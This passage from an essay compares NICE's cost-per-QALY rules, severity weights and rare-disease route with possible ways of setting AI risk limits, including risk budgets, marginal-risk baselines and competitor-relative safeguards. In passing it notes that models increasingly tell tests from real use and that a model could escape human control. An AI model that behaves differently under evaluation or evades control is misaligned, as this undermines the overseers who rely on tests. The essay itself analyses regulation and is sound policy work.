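The lack of a fixed budget for AI harms is a serious problem for the comparison with NICE. Both sides of the dispute over the York estimate are trying to measure a real quantity, the health that the NHS gives up when it spends money. There is no comparable quantity to measure for AI. A limit on risk would be more like the government's £60,000 value for a QALY, which reflects how much people value a QALY rather than what they must give up to get it.

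A government could create a budget by capping the total risk from all AI systems. Suppose the limit of 0.1 percentage points in the earlier example of biological attacks applied to all companies' models combined. Ten models that each added 0.01 points would use up the cap, and a company could release an eleventh only if one of the ten were withdrawn. Releasing a model would then have an opportunity cost, the benefits of whichever model it kept out. The regulator would want to get the most benefit from each hundredth of a point of risk, as NICE does from each pound.

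The closest published scheme appears to be *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a "risk budget" that limits how much each component of an AI system may contribute to the system's risk. But this budget divides the risk of one system, whereas the NHS budget covers every treatment.

A cap across all systems would be much harder to run than a budget in pounds:

- Risks don't add up the way that costs do. Two models that give the same instructions for growing a virus may be little more dangerous than one, but two models with different strengths may be more dangerous together than the sum of their separate risks.
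- The regulator would need estimates of probability that nobody can yet make reliably.
- Some releases are permanent. The NHS can stop paying for a drug, but a developer can't recall an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep, so the model would use up its share of the cap for good.
- If the regulator dealt with applications in order, a mediocre model released in January could keep out a much better one in June.

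Expert evaluators also have limited time, and a month spent testing one model can't be spent on another. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the most intensive testing and outside audits for open-weight models that are more capable than the best closed ones. It also notes that testing has become harder because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. However, a shortage of evaluators is a reason to make a model wait, and it doesn't affect how much risk is acceptable.

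Cybersecurity has something closer to the NHS budget, because the people who repair software can fix only so many flaws. Suppose they can fix 1,000 serious flaws a month and attackers using existing models find 900. A new model that helps attackers find another 100 does little lasting damage. The next model that adds 100 leaves 100 flaws unrepaired every month, which harms the users of whatever software the defenders didn't get to. Economists might measure this harm as the York team did, by comparing break-ins at organisations that spend more and less on security.

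But a model that finds flaws can also help defenders fix them, so its release may increase the repair capacity it uses up, whereas no drug increases the NHS budget. Repair capacity is also relevant only to cyberattack. A biased program for choosing tenants, for example, uses none of it. For most harms, the only possible budget is a cap on total risk, which a government would have to impose.

### Marginal risk

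AI companies mostly avoid the question of total risk by looking at marginal risk, the increase in risk over some baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers safety frameworks especially valuable when a new model creates "heightened marginal risk" and isn't just another way of doing what existing tools already do. This makes sense for a single release, because blocking a model that only repeats what anyone can find in a library deprives users of its benefits without protecting anyone.

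Koessler and colleagues also favour using marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattack. They add that companies should state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

NICE's ICER is also a marginal measure, and each drug that NICE recommends becomes part of the current care that the next drug has to beat. But the NHS pays for all of these drugs from one budget, so somebody notices when small increases in spending add up to a large bill, whereas small increases in AI risk can add up without anyone noticing.

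Suppose a company may release any model that adds no more than 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, which starts at 0.10%. The first model raises it to 0.11%. The company that makes the second model compares it with a world in which the first already exists, finds an increase of 0.01 points and releases it. After fifty such models the chance is 0.60%, six times what it was, and every release has passed the test. The risk grows even faster under a relative limit. If each model raises it by 5%, fifty models multiply it by more than eleven.

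*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily cause this kind of exponential growth, and calls it a "slippery slope", especially for open-weight models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It reviewed developers' policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they use.

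Other industries also compare new systems with existing ones, but more strictly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a principle in European transport regulation, known by the French acronym GAMAB, that a new system must be at least as safe as the best existing ones. Even a slightly more dangerous train would break this rule, so small increases in risk can't accumulate.

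The test is even weaker if the baseline is a competitor's model. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred to this comparison in some form in their policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and judge that the overall risk won't meaningfully increase.

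That last judgment is harder than it sounds. A terrorist may not know which model is the most dangerous and may use the most famous one, so weaker safeguards on that model matter. Bad health advice harms more people if more companies' models give it. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second such model could roughly double the chance that at least one of them escapes. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept lower safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers.

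To fix this, a regulator could measure what each release adds to the risk today and subtract that from a total allowance that began on a fixed date, such as 2023. A copy of a model that anyone can already download would add nothing, so it would use none of the allowance. Only comparing every model with the fixed date would be worse, because it would block these harmless copies. In the example above, a ceiling of 0.20% would stop releases after the tenth model, unless a company withdrew an earlier one or made the next one safer. Someone would have to keep the running total for the whole industry, which no company can do by testing its own models.

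## Giving more weight to severe illness

NICE normally counts a QALY the same whoever gains it. Since 2009 it has made exceptions for people who are dying or very ill, and has accepted that other patients will lose more health as a result. The first exception was for treatments that extend the lives of people who are close to death. In 2022 NICE replaced it with a rule for severe illness in general.

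### The end-of-life criteria

In the late 2000s NICE was heavily criticised for turning down cancer drugs that could give patients a few more weeks or months. Some NHS patients were paying for such drugs themselves, and NICE presented its new rule partly as a way to help settle the argument over these "co-payments". The Independent's *Nice eases cancer drug rationing* reported that NICE's chairman, Michael Rawlins, told the BBC the extra weeks and months "can be very special".

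The rule took effect on 5 January 2009. NICE's *Appraising life-extending, end of life treatments* (2009) set three conditions for relaxing the usual limit of £30,000 per QALY:

- The patients normally had less than 24 months to live.
- The evidence showed that the treatment extended life, normally by at least three months compared with current care.
- The treatment was for a small group of patients. NICE later dropped this condition.

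A committee then made two calculations. Suppose a drug cost an extra £15,000 and gave patients six more months at a utility of 0.5. It would add a quarter of a QALY, giving an ICER of £60,000. The committee first recalculated the ICER as if patients had normal health for their age during the extra months. If that meant a utility of 0.8, the ICER fell to £37,500. It also worked out how much extra weight each QALY would need to bring the original ICER within the normal range. Here each QALY would have to count double, which was more than NICE usually allowed. The limit settled at about £50,000 per QALY, equivalent to a weight of roughly 1.7.

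Between 2009 and 2011, the rule gave people with late-stage cancer an estimated 12,401 QALYs a year but took between 18,330 and 27,496 a year from other patients. The estimate comes from a 2013 paper by Collins and Latimer, which *NICE's new methods* cites in a critique of NICE's more recent changes. Both ends of the range imply extra spending of about £550 million a year, which would produce 18,330 QALYs at £30,000 each or 27,496 at £20,000 each. At the health department's figure of £15,000 per QALY, the loss would be almost 37,000 QALYs a year, or about three for every one gained.

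Someone might still defend the rule by arguing that a dying patient's QALY should count 1.7 times as much as anyone else's. With that weight, the 12,401 QALYs become about 21,100. This exceeds the loss only if the NHS has to spend more than about £26,000 to produce a QALY elsewhere, twice the York team's central estimate.

It also isn't clear that the public wanted this trade. In a survey for the NICE Decision Support Unit, a university group that advises NICE on methods, members of the public chose which of two patients to treat. They chose mainly by the size of the health gain, and the researchers found no evidence that people would on average give up total health to favour patients near the end of life. The Office of Health Economics says British studies typically find this. In its *Review of methods for health technology evaluation programmes* (2021), NICE found no evidence that society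 values end-of-life treatments over others, but did find evidence that society values treating very severe disease, and proposed a rule based on severity.

### How the severity modifier works

NICE defines severity as the future health that patients lose under current care. A disease with a good existing treatment may therefore count as mild even if it would kill an untreated patient within weeks. Past suffering doesn't count, so someone ill since childhood gets no more weight than someone who fell ill last month and has the same prospects.

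The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate how many QALYs people of the same age and sex in the general population can expect over the rest of their lives.
2. Estimate how many QALYs the patients can expect under current NHS care.
3. Subtract the second figure from the first. The result is the absolute QALY shortfall.
4. Divide the absolute shortfall by the first figure. The result is the proportional QALY shortfall.

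Analysts discount future QALYs by 3.5% a year, so a year of full health twenty years from now counts for about half a QALY. *Technical Support Document 23* (Wailoo, 2024), a guide to these calculations, gives the example of a group of patients with an average age of 62, a third of them women. Similar people in the general population can expect 22.1 more years of life and 17.35 QALYs, or 11.96 after discounting. If the patients can expect only 6.03 discounted QALYs, their absolute shortfall is 5.93 and their proportional shortfall is 0.50. NICE gives no extra weight to a treatment for these patients, even though they have lost about half their future health.

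NICE sets these cut-offs:

| Weight on each QALY gained | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 12 QALYs | Less than 0.85 |
| 1.2 | 12 to 18 QALYs | 0.85 to 0.95 |
| 1.7 | At least 18 QALYs | At least 0.95 |

If the two measures give different weights, the committee uses the higher one. A shortfall exactly on a cut-off also gets the higher weight.

Two patients can each lose 90% of their future health and still receive different weights. The first would have had 20 QALYs and loses 18. Her proportional shortfall of 0.90 gives a weight of 1.2, but her absolute shortfall is exactly 18, which gives 1.7, so NICE uses 1.7. The second would have had 8 QALYs and loses 7.2. His absolute shortfall is too small to count, so he gets 1.2 for his proportional shortfall. Under the current standard threshold, the NHS could pay up to £59,500 per QALY for her and £42,000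 for him.

The first patient is almost certainly younger, because young people have more future health to lose. Absolute shortfall favours them so strongly that, when NICE designed the rule, people over about 62 could hardly ever reach even the lower cut-off. Proportional shortfall gives older patients another way to qualify. *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights*, by Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues, analysed past decisions and found that every one with an absolute shortfall above 18 QALYs concerned patients who started treatment before the age of 20. The end-of-life criteria had almost never helped anyone under 40.

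Other countries have chosen one measure or the other, according to *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales* (Hayes, Radu and colleagues, 2024). Norway uses absolute shortfall. Under the original proposal for its system, the limit on cost per QALY rises from about £19,300 to £58,000 across six classes of severity. The Netherlands uses proportional shortfall, with limits of about £17,000, £42,000 and £67,000. In principle, it doesn't pay for treatments of conditions that take away less than 10% of a patient's future health. NICE never lowers its standard threshold for less severe conditions.

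The steps between NICE's weights are large. If the first patient lost 17.9 QALYs instead of 18, the limit for her treatment would drop by £17,500 per QALY. The estimate of her loss depends on a model of how she would fare under current care, and no such model is accurate to a tenth of a QALY. A company with a drug near a cut-off therefore has a strong incentive to argue over the model.

Changing how health is scored can also move patients across a cut-off. The new EQ-5D-5L value set scores poor health less harshly, which raises the QALYs expected both for patients under current care and for the general population, since many people in the general population have health problems. The increase can be larger for patients who live with an illness for decades, which shrinks their shortfall. People with advanced cancer have few remaining years to rescore, so their absolute shortfall grows a little.

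Wailoo, Biz and Hernández Alava (2026), in *What is the impact of EQ-5D-5L vs 3L on NICE Severity Weights?*, recalculated the shortfalls for 39 past decisions. One treatment's weight fell from 1.7 to 1.2, and the average weight fell from 1.133 to 1.121. In a second sample of 18 decisions, which the researchers chose because the illnesses were severe or close to a cut-off, one more treatment's weight fell by the same amount. According to NICE, the patients' average age was four in one of these two cases and sixty in the other.

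Few weights changed, because most depend on proportional shortfall, which the new scores barely affect near the cut-offs. But the limit for the two treatments whose weights fell would now be £42,000 per QALY instead of £59,500, even though their patients are as ill as before.

### The £40,000 drug again

The weight enters the formula for net health benefit as a multiplier on the QALYs gained:

Weighted net health benefit = (weight × QALYs gained) − (extra cost ÷ threshold)

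The drug in the previous section that added one QALY for £40,000 reduced the nation's health at every threshold in the table. A severity weight changes some of the results:

| Cost of one QALY elsewhere in the NHS | No weight | Weight of 1.2 | Weight of 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £35,000 | −0.14 | +0.06 | +0.56 |
| £25,000 | −0.60 | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| £15,000 | −1.67 | −1.47 | −0.97 |

At £35,000, a weight of 1.2 turns a small loss into a small gain. The drug works no better than before, and other patients still lose 1.14 QALYs for each one it adds, but the committee has decided that the added QALY is worth more than those lost.

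NICE requires analysts to present net health benefit both with and without the severity weight, using values of £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY. The unweighted figures show how a recommendation would affect the population's health, so anyone who disagrees with the weight can still see how much health NICE is giving up for it. The weighted figures show whether the committee's concern for severely ill patients is enough to justify that loss. But if the York team is right, even the unweighted figures calculated at £25,000 greatly understate the loss.

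*NICE's new methods* makes the more basic objection that NICE gives extra weight to severely ill patients who receive a new drug but not to the patients whose care is cut to pay for it, some of whom may be just as ill. For example, a hospice that loses a nurse also serves people near death. If both groups had a weight of 1.2, the £40,000 drug would again be a loss at £35,000, because multiplying the gains and losses by the same number doesn't change which is larger. NICE could hardly apply such weights now, because it doesn't know which services the NHS cuts to pay for a new drug.

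### Keeping the average weight level

NICE tried to set the severity modifier so that the overall loss to other patients would be the same as under the rule it replaced, although it could have made the modifier much more generous. It chose the cut-offs and weights by testing them on its own past decisions.

Wailoo and colleagues used the confidential data to study 555 decisions from 2009 to 2024. Of the 464 made before the change, about 17.5% had met the end-of-life criteria. Giving those a weight of 1.7 and the others a weight of 1 produces an average of about 1.12. Under the severity modifier, 62.5% of the same 464 decisions would have had a weight of 1, 29.3% a weight of 1.2 and 8.2% a weight of 1.7, for an average of 1.116. The average was 1.125 in the 91 decisions that NICE then made under the modifier, and chance could easily account for the difference.

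The average weight stayed level because the new rule reduced the weight for some patients and increased it for others. Of the earlier decisions that had met the end-of-life criteria, 91% would still have received extra weight, but for most it would have been 1.2. About a quarter of the other decisions would have received extra weight for the first time. Patient groups noticed the reductions, and when NICE rejected Enhertu, a drug for advanced breast cancer, critics blamed the new rule. NICE replied that Enhertu would not necessarily have received the full 1.7 under the old rule, and that it was now approving 80% of cancer treatments, up from 75%.

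NICE funded the study and employs four of its six authors, and the researchers couldn't calculate a shortfall for more than a third of the older decisions. The more important limitation is that NICE's definition of neutrality counts every decision equally. A drug for 50,000 patients affects the NHS budget far more than a drug for 50 at the same price, yet each contributes one weight to the average. If the drugs with high weights have the most patients, the average can stay level while other patients lose much more health.

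Neutrality also kept the total extra weight the same as under the old rule, which NICE no longer thought the evidence supported. The new system spread that weight over a wider range of patients, but NICE hadn't established that an average weight of 1.12 was right.

The government ended this balance in April 2026 by raising the standard threshold. Because the weights multiply the threshold, a £5,000 increase for ordinary treatments became an £8,500 increase for the most severe conditions, and NICE didn't tighten any other tier to compensate.

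### What the public would give up

Most studies find that people want to give priority to the severely ill. *Does the Public Prefer Health Gain for Cancer Patients?*, a systematic review, describes an earlier review in which a majority of 19 studies found this preference, and adds 12 studies with broadly similar results. But the size of the preference depends heavily on how researchers ask about it. Hayes and colleagues cite one review in which estimates of the relative weight people give to health gains for the severely ill ranged from less than 1, meaning less weight than gains for other patients, to more than 100.

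Their own survey used the person trade-off method, in which respondents say how many people in one group would have to benefit to match a benefit to people in another. If someone thinks that helping 100 severely ill people is as good as helping 170 mildly ill people by the same amount, they give the severely ill a weight of 1.7. The researchers analysed 990 complete responses from a sample that matched the population of England and Wales by age and sex. Respondents began to call a condition "severe" when it took about 50% of a patient's future health and "very severe" at about 65%, whereas NICE's cut-offs are 85% and 95%.

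Relative to the weight for patients who lose 20% of their future health, the median respondent's weight rose quickly and then levelled off at about 1.7 for losses above 65%. So the public would give a patient who loses 70% a weight of about 1.7, while NICE would usually give them no extra weight. The ABPI paid for the survey, and its members are drug companies that would profit from lower cut-offs. The journal version, *Understanding Societal Preferences for Priority by Disease Severity in England and Wales* (2026), is more cautious and calls for further research on patients of other ages and on discounting. It also warns that the results for absolute shortfall aren't directly comparable with NICE's cut-offs.

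NICE approached the question differently in a public dialogue called NICE Listens, which ran from July to September 2025. The organisers recruited 30 people, of whom 23 completed all four workshops. According to the report NICE commissioned, many participants accepted from the start that severe illness deserved extra weight. Few had realised that paying for a new drug means cutting something else. Once they understood this, many wanted NICE to use the modifier only occasionally, for treatments that work very well.

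The participants preferred the severity modifier to the end-of-life criteria, but they were unhappy that it still applied so often to drugs for terminal cancer. Many would rather have spent the money on palliative care than on a little more time for older people who were already dying. They found the cut-offs arbitrary, and some asked why NICE didn't use a sliding scale. There was strong support for also giving extra weight to treatments that prevent an illness from becoming severe.

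They also learned that NICE had applied extra weight in 35% of decisions over two and a half years, and some concluded that the standard threshold must be too low. The frequency was a reasonable concern, because as more treatments qualify for extra weight, the modifier becomes harder to distinguish from a general increase in what the NHS will pay. Lowering the first cut-off to 50%, as the survey might suggest, would make the two much harder to tell apart.

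Twenty-three people are too few to settle what the weights should be, but their change of mind is a reason to be careful with the survey, because a preference for the severely ill may weaken when people think about who would lose out. NICE planned no immediate changes after the dialogue and recommended testing whether the weights of 1, 1.2 and 1.7 fit public values. The main phase of a larger study began in January 2026. NICE expects the final report by the end of 2027 (*Questions from the public*, 2026), when it will have used the weights for nearly six years.

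### Severity of need and severity of harm

AI companies set stricter bars for more severe harms, whereas NICE relaxes its limit for more severe illnesses. A company therefore can't justify a stricter bar for biological weapons by pointing out that NICE takes severity into account.

The severity modifier supports leniency for AI that meets a grave need. Suppose a program that helps almost completely paralysed people communicate does its users as much good in a year as 100 QALYs, but its mistakes do harm worth 110 QALYs to other people, perhaps by sending carers to the wrong emergency. The harm exceeds the unweighted benefit, but a weight of 1.2 on the users' gains raises the benefit to 120 QALYs, and the program passes. A dictation program for office workers with the same results would fail because its users' gains would not qualify for the weight.

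This leniency has a limit, because NICE subtracts a drug's side effects from its benefits before applying the weight. If the harm worth 110 QALYs fell on the paralysed users themselves, they would have a net loss of 10 QALYs, which a weight of 1.7 would turn into a loss of 17. The severity modifier can therefore justify harm to other people, but never a product that does its own users more harm than good. It may well be unable to justify a chatbot for people in a mental health crisis, because the people the chatbot might harm have the same illness as the people it might help.

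The extra weight also applies only to a particular use of a treatment. NICE calculates the shortfall for the patients who will receive the treatment, and considers later extensions of the licence separately. Under the end-of-life criteria, committees also had to consider the total number of patients across all of a drug's licensed uses. Without rules like these, a company could win approval for a drug for a few dying patients and then sell it to other patients at the same price.

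General-purpose AI models are an extreme case of this problem. A developer could ask for a lower bar because its model might help cancer patients, even though most people would use it to write emails. A regulator that followed NICE could apply a lower bar to a medical version available only to hospitals, and would judge the general release separately. OpenAI's staged release of Astra was structured somewhat like this.

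Any estimate of expected damage already accounts for the size of a harm, so a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths counts the same as ten certain deaths. A deployment bar that is stricter than this about grave harms treats the 1% chance as worse. The severity modifier doesn't support that judgment, so the stricter bar needs a separate argument.

The objection in *NICE's new methods* comes closest to giving a reason. If very ill people's health deserves extra weight when they gain it, it should also get extra weight when they lose it. We could extend this to people an AI system would make very ill. Someone who dies in an engineered pandemic loses all their future health, so if we give priority to the worst off, we might multiply that loss by 1.7.

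But NICE has never used its weights in this way, and the factor would be far too small to explain how much stricter companies already are about biological weapons than about everyday errors. If that much extra strictness is right, it must be for other reasons, such as that the victims never agreed to the risk.

The modifier's two measures of severity do carry over to harm. NICE uses whichever gives the higher weight, so it counts both a large total loss and the loss of nearly everything a person had left. AI rules tend to count only the total. California's law, for instance, defines a catastrophe by the number of casualties or the cost of the damage. A chatbot that drives one teenager to suicide would not meet that definition, although the teenager loses everything. A regulator could measure both the total harm and the share of a victim's future that the harm destroys, and apply the stricter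 of the two resulting bars.

The rule for borderline cases should then be reversed too. When a patient falls exactly on a cut-off, NICE favours the patient by applying the higher weight. For a dangerous capability, the cautious choice is the stricter tier. OpenAI treated Astra this way when it could not yet rule out a Critical rating.

### Loosening one tier by tightening another

NICE's attempt to keep the average weight constant suggests a rule for AI regulators, under which they could loosen the bar for one group of systems only if they tightened it for another. This would be useful because every developer can find a reason why its product deserves an exception. If each exception meant a stricter bar for other products, the developers of those products would have an interest in arguing against it.

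Suppose a regulator allows health chatbots to cause no more than 10 serious injuries a year per million users. Five million people use them for general wellbeing, and another five million use them for severe conditions that nobody else is treating, so the rule permits up to 100 injuries a year in total. The regulator then raises the limit for the second group to 14 per million, because its users have the greater need, and lowers the limit for the first group to 6. The average limit is still 10 per million, so the permitted total is still 100.

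Suppose three million people then switch to the chatbots for severe conditions. The average of the two limits stays the same, but the permitted total rises to 124 injuries. NICE's method has the same flaw, since it counts decisions rather than patients. The flaw would matter more for AI, because a successful product can gain millions of users in a few weeks. The regulator would have to weight each limit by the number of people exposed and adjust the limits as that number changed.

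The trades also have to be between similar harms. A regulator that required chatbots to get fewer dates wrong in return for a looser bar on biological weapons could still meet some average standard, but it would make a pandemic more likely in exchange for a minor convenience. NICE can trade one patient group against another because it measures both in QALYs and both draw on one budget. Injuries from two kinds of health chatbot are similar enough to trade in this way, but chatbot injuries are probably too different from deaths caused by a pathogen.

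A neutral rule also preserves the level of risk it starts with, whether or not that level is acceptable. NICE inherited an average weight of about 1.12 from the end-of-life criteria. An AI regulator would inherit whatever risks companies were already taking when the rule began, and no company has published those risks. The regulator would have to decide whether the total was acceptable before promising to keep it constant.

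## A higher threshold for very rare diseases

NICE accepts its highest costs per QALY, up to £300,000, for a small number of drugs that treat very rare diseases. These drugs go through a separate process, the highly specialised technologies (HST) route, which opened in 2013.

NICE's *Interim Process and Methods of the Highly Specialised Technologies Programme* (2013) gives three reasons for treating very rare diseases differently. The patients are vulnerable and have few other treatments. The evidence is limited, since it is hard to run a trial with a few dozen patients. Companies struggle to earn a reasonable return on their research when they can sell to so few people.

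To see how much the last reason matters, suppose a company needs to recover £30 million of research costs from the NHS. It has to charge £1,000 per patient if there are 30,000 patients, but £100,000 if there are only 300. Even if the drug works equally well in both cases, this part of the ICER is a hundred times higher for the rare disease.

### How the limit rises with the benefit

The first HST committees didn't have to calculate an ICER. In October 2016 NICE and NHS England, the health service's central body, proposed automatic funding for HST drugs that cost up to £100,000 per QALY, which they described as five times the bottom of the standard range at the time. Drugs above the limit would have had to compete for money with other specialised treatments. *NICE's proposed new QALY modifier for appraising highly specialised technologies* (Raftery, 2017) reports considerable opposition to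 the plan from companies and from patient and carer groups, 77% of which said they had received payments from industry.

NICE kept £100,000 as the base and added a weight for drugs with very large benefits. NICE (2017) pointed out that most HST drugs added about ten times as many QALYs per patient as ordinary ones, which added less than one on average, and argued that the highest premium should go to the greatest benefit. For gains between 10 and 30 QALYs per patient, the weight is:

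Weight = 1 + (QALYs gained − 10) ÷ 10

The weight is 1 for drugs that add fewer than 10 QALYs and 3 for drugs that add more than 30. A drug that adds 20 QALYs has a weight of 2, so its limit is £200,000 per QALY.

| QALYs gained per patient | Weight | Limit per QALY | Most the NHS would pay per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | £100,000 | £1 million |
| 20 | 2 | £200,000 | £4 million |
| 30 | 3 | £300,000 | £9 million |

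Doubling the benefit from 10 to 20 QALYs quadruples what the NHS will pay, because it buys twice as many QALYs and pays twice as much for each. If the NHS can produce a QALY elsewhere for £15,000, other patients lose about 267 QALYs when it spends £4 million to give one person 20, or about 13 for every QALY gained. The severity modifier doesn't apply to these drugs, because NICE considers severity when it decides which drugs may use the route.

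### Who qualifies

NICE's *Highly specialised technologies* (2025) sets out the entry criteria that have applied since April 2025. A drug must meet all four:

- No more than one person in 50,000 in England has the disease, which comes to about 1,100 people. The disease is lifelong and has an exceptional impact on patients and their families.
- The drug is an innovation. A new use for an existing medicine doesn't count.
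- No more than 300 people in England are eligible for the drug under its licence, and it is the first licensed treatment for the disease.
- Existing care is inadequate, and the drug is likely to be substantially better.

A board at NICE votes on each criterion. NICE acknowledges that each drug it recommends through this route takes money from NHS activities that would be expected to produce more health. The limit of 300 patients is meant to contain that loss, but there is no limit on the number of drugs that can use the route.

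### Whether rarity should count

McCabe, Claxton and Tsuchiya (2005), in *Orphan drugs and the NHS*, made the main objection eight years before the HST route existed. They imagine two diseases that are identical except that one is ten times rarer. Treatment costs £1,000 per patient for the rare disease and £100 for the common one, and the budget is £1,000. Treating the patient with the rare disease means leaving ten equally sick people untreated, so it values that patient's health at ten times that of each of the others.

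They also reject the argument from development costs. They see no reason to subsidise companies to produce a health gain that society values at less than it costs. They also don't think limited evidence calls for a special route, since a mistake about a drug for 50 people does less damage than one about a drug for 50,000, and the standard methods can already take this into account.

According to OHE (2020), the case for a higher threshold is that companies would otherwise have little reason to develop drugs for very rare diseases. But OHE accepts that paying more implies valuing these patients' health more highly, and that this needs its own ethical justification.

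Severe illness and a lack of other treatments are good reasons to help patients with very rare diseases, but they don't explain the higher threshold, because they apply equally to patients with common diseases that nobody can treat. NICE gives those patients a severity weight of at most 1.7, which raises the limit to £59,500 per QALY. *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue*, a study of the first 13 HST appraisals, found that NICE had never clearly explained why very rare diseases deserve a much higher threshold, or why merely rare diseases get no increase. It suggests that NICE may have been swayed by a small, identifiable group of patients, many of them children, whose families can speak to the committee in person.

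The public doesn't seem to value rarity for its own sake. When NICE consulted its Citizens Council in 2004, most members thought drugs for very rare diseases should be treated differently, but they didn't think rarity alone justified a higher price. According to *Social Preferences for Orphan Drugs*, they cared more about how severe the disease was, whether it threatened life and how much the drug improved health. Global Genes' *Why Rare Disease Patients Should Worry About the Shifting Discussion* describes a later British survey that also found no preference for paying more for rarity alone.

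### Cerliponase alfa

CLN2, a form of Batten disease, is an inherited condition that usually appears in a child's second year. Children with CLN2 lose their speech, movement and sight, and die by early adolescence. The drug cerliponase alfa slows the disease.

When NICE first appraised the drug, 30 to 50 patients in the UK were eligible, with three to six more expected each year. The committee estimated that each patient would gain more than 30 QALYs, enough for the maximum weight. Even so, the ICER was above £300,000 before a confidential discount. NICE provisionally rejected the drug twice, then recommended it under a managed access agreement, under which the NHS paid for it for a limited time while doctors collected more evidence.

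The drug costs over £500,000 per patient per year, according to National Health Executive's *NICE agrees deal for access to rare disease treatment*. A year of treatment can add at most one QALY to a child's life, so the ICER at that price couldn't fall below £500,000 per QALY, leaving aside savings on other care and benefits to parents. The company, BioMarin, would have had to cut the price by at least 40% to reach NICE's limit.

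NICE reviewed the drug again as the agreement was ending. Every child in the clinical trials had received the drug, so there was no control group. At a later appeal, one speaker argued that the committee had six years of data from the agreement, in which none of the children's movement and language scores had changed. The committee had already given the QALYs extra weight. But it found little long-term evidence, and its most likely ICER was still higher than NICE accepts for HST drugs, according to a statement quoted in Hello Rayo's *Only drug to treat debilitating childhood disease will no longer be funded*.

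BioMarin then chose not to negotiate over the price, according to NICE's *Final decision on cerliponase alfa for Batten disease treatment confirmed*. NICE rejected the drug on 18 February 2026 in its final guidance, *Cerliponase alfa for treating neuronal ceroid lipofuscinosis type 2* (2026). Children already taking it can continue, but the NHS will not normally provide it to newly diagnosed children. The rejection shows that the HST route has an upper limit, which was reasonable to doubt after NICE recommended all of the first 13 drugs to go through it.

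### The 300-patient boundary

A drug that just misses the entry criteria is assessed against the standard threshold. Suppose a drug adds 20 QALYs per patient and 300 people are eligible. The NHS could pay up to £4 million per patient, or £1.2 billion in total. If 301 people were eligible, the limit would drop to £59,500 per QALY, even with the full severity weight, and the NHS could pay up to £1.19 million per patient, or about £358 million in total.

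The extra patient has reduced the company's maximum revenue by £842 million. The company would need more than 1,000 patients at the standard threshold to earn as much as it could from 300 through the HST route. It therefore has a strong incentive to seek a licence for 300 people, even if the drug would help 900.

Some drugs fall just outside the boundary. Before changing its criteria, NICE (2024) applied a draft of the new ones to 25 past cases, and three drugs would have qualified. Omaveloxolone, a treatment for the inherited nerve disease Friedreich's ataxia, failed only because more than 300 people were eligible for it.

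NICE is aware of the incentive to define patient groups narrowly. In NICE's *Refinement of Highly Specialised Technologies Routing Criteria*, it describes a "perverse incentive" for a manufacturer to restrict a drug's first licence to 300 patients when more could benefit. The criteria try to prevent this in several ways:

- NICE counts everyone who could receive the drug under its licence, not just those the company expects to treat.
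- The drug must be unlikely to suit other people with the same disease in future.
- If the company later extends the licence to another group, that group doesn't get the higher threshold. Burosumab, a drug for an inherited bone disease, went through the HST route for children, but NICE used the standard route when the company extended it to adults.
- A genetic subtype counts as a separate disease only if the difference matters clinically.

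This last rule responds to a prediction by McCabe and colleagues that genetics would split common diseases into many rare ones and that companies would take full advantage. The rule prevents only some of this. For example, people with Crohn's disease who carry a particular mutation don't count as a separate group, because the mutation doesn't change how they respond to treatment. But when NICE tested the draft criteria, it accepted a form of motor neurone disease caused by mutations in one gene, because patients with it have a different clinical outcome.

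NICE also refused to apply the limit of 300 flexibly, saying this would make its decisions less predictable. It gave way on some other points, for example by dropping proposals to exclude diseases that come and go, and drugs in trials for other conditions.

Aitken and Orchard, in *Highly Specialised and Highly Selective*, found that NICE had considered nine treatments under the new criteria by May 2026 and accepted one. Only three met the rarity criterion, and only one met the criterion on existing treatments. NICE and the manufacturers often disagreed about how many people had the disease or could be treated. Companies pushing for low numbers could explain this, but honest estimates for very rare diseases also vary a lot. Nobody seems to have measured how often companies narrow a licence to qualify.

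Drug companies complain that many treatments fall between the two routes. pharmaphorum's *A step forward, but not the finish line*, written by two executives at the drug company Ascendis Pharma, argues that some of these treatments never reach patients as a result. NICE shows some flexibility towards rare diseases in its standard route, according to *Are NICE Methods Appropriate for Rare Diseases* (2024), but the price limit there is still far lower than in the other route.

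### Small groups of AI users

Some AI systems also serve very few people. A developer might build speech recognition for people whose speech is slurred by a rare disease, a medical translation app for a language with 5,000 speakers, or a program for the few doctors who treat one metabolic disorder. Should a regulator accept more risk from these systems than from ones with millions of users?

The argument from fixed costs applies to safety testing. A thorough test that costs £2 million works out at £400 per user for the translation app, but only 20p per user for an app with ten million users. The small developer might abandon the app, leaving its users with nothing.

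The cost of building the system is a weaker argument. NICE excludes repurposed drugs from the HST route partly because they are already on the market and have had some safety testing. Most small AI tools would probably fail the same criterion, because their developers adapt a general model that another company has already paid to train.

A more serious difference is who the exception harms. When NICE raises the threshold for a rare disease, patients with that disease benefit and other patients lose care. If a regulator lowers the safety bar for the translation app, the people most exposed to its mistakes are the 5,000 speakers themselves. They would be more likely than English speakers to receive the wrong drug dose, only because few people speak their language.

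The closer equivalent of the HST route would be for the government to pay for the £2 million test. The app would then have to meet the same bar as any other, and taxpayers would cover the extra cost, much as the rest of the NHS covers the extra cost of an HST drug. A lower bar is easier to defend if no amount of money would get the app to meet that bar and its users are worse off without it.

### Keeping a small system small

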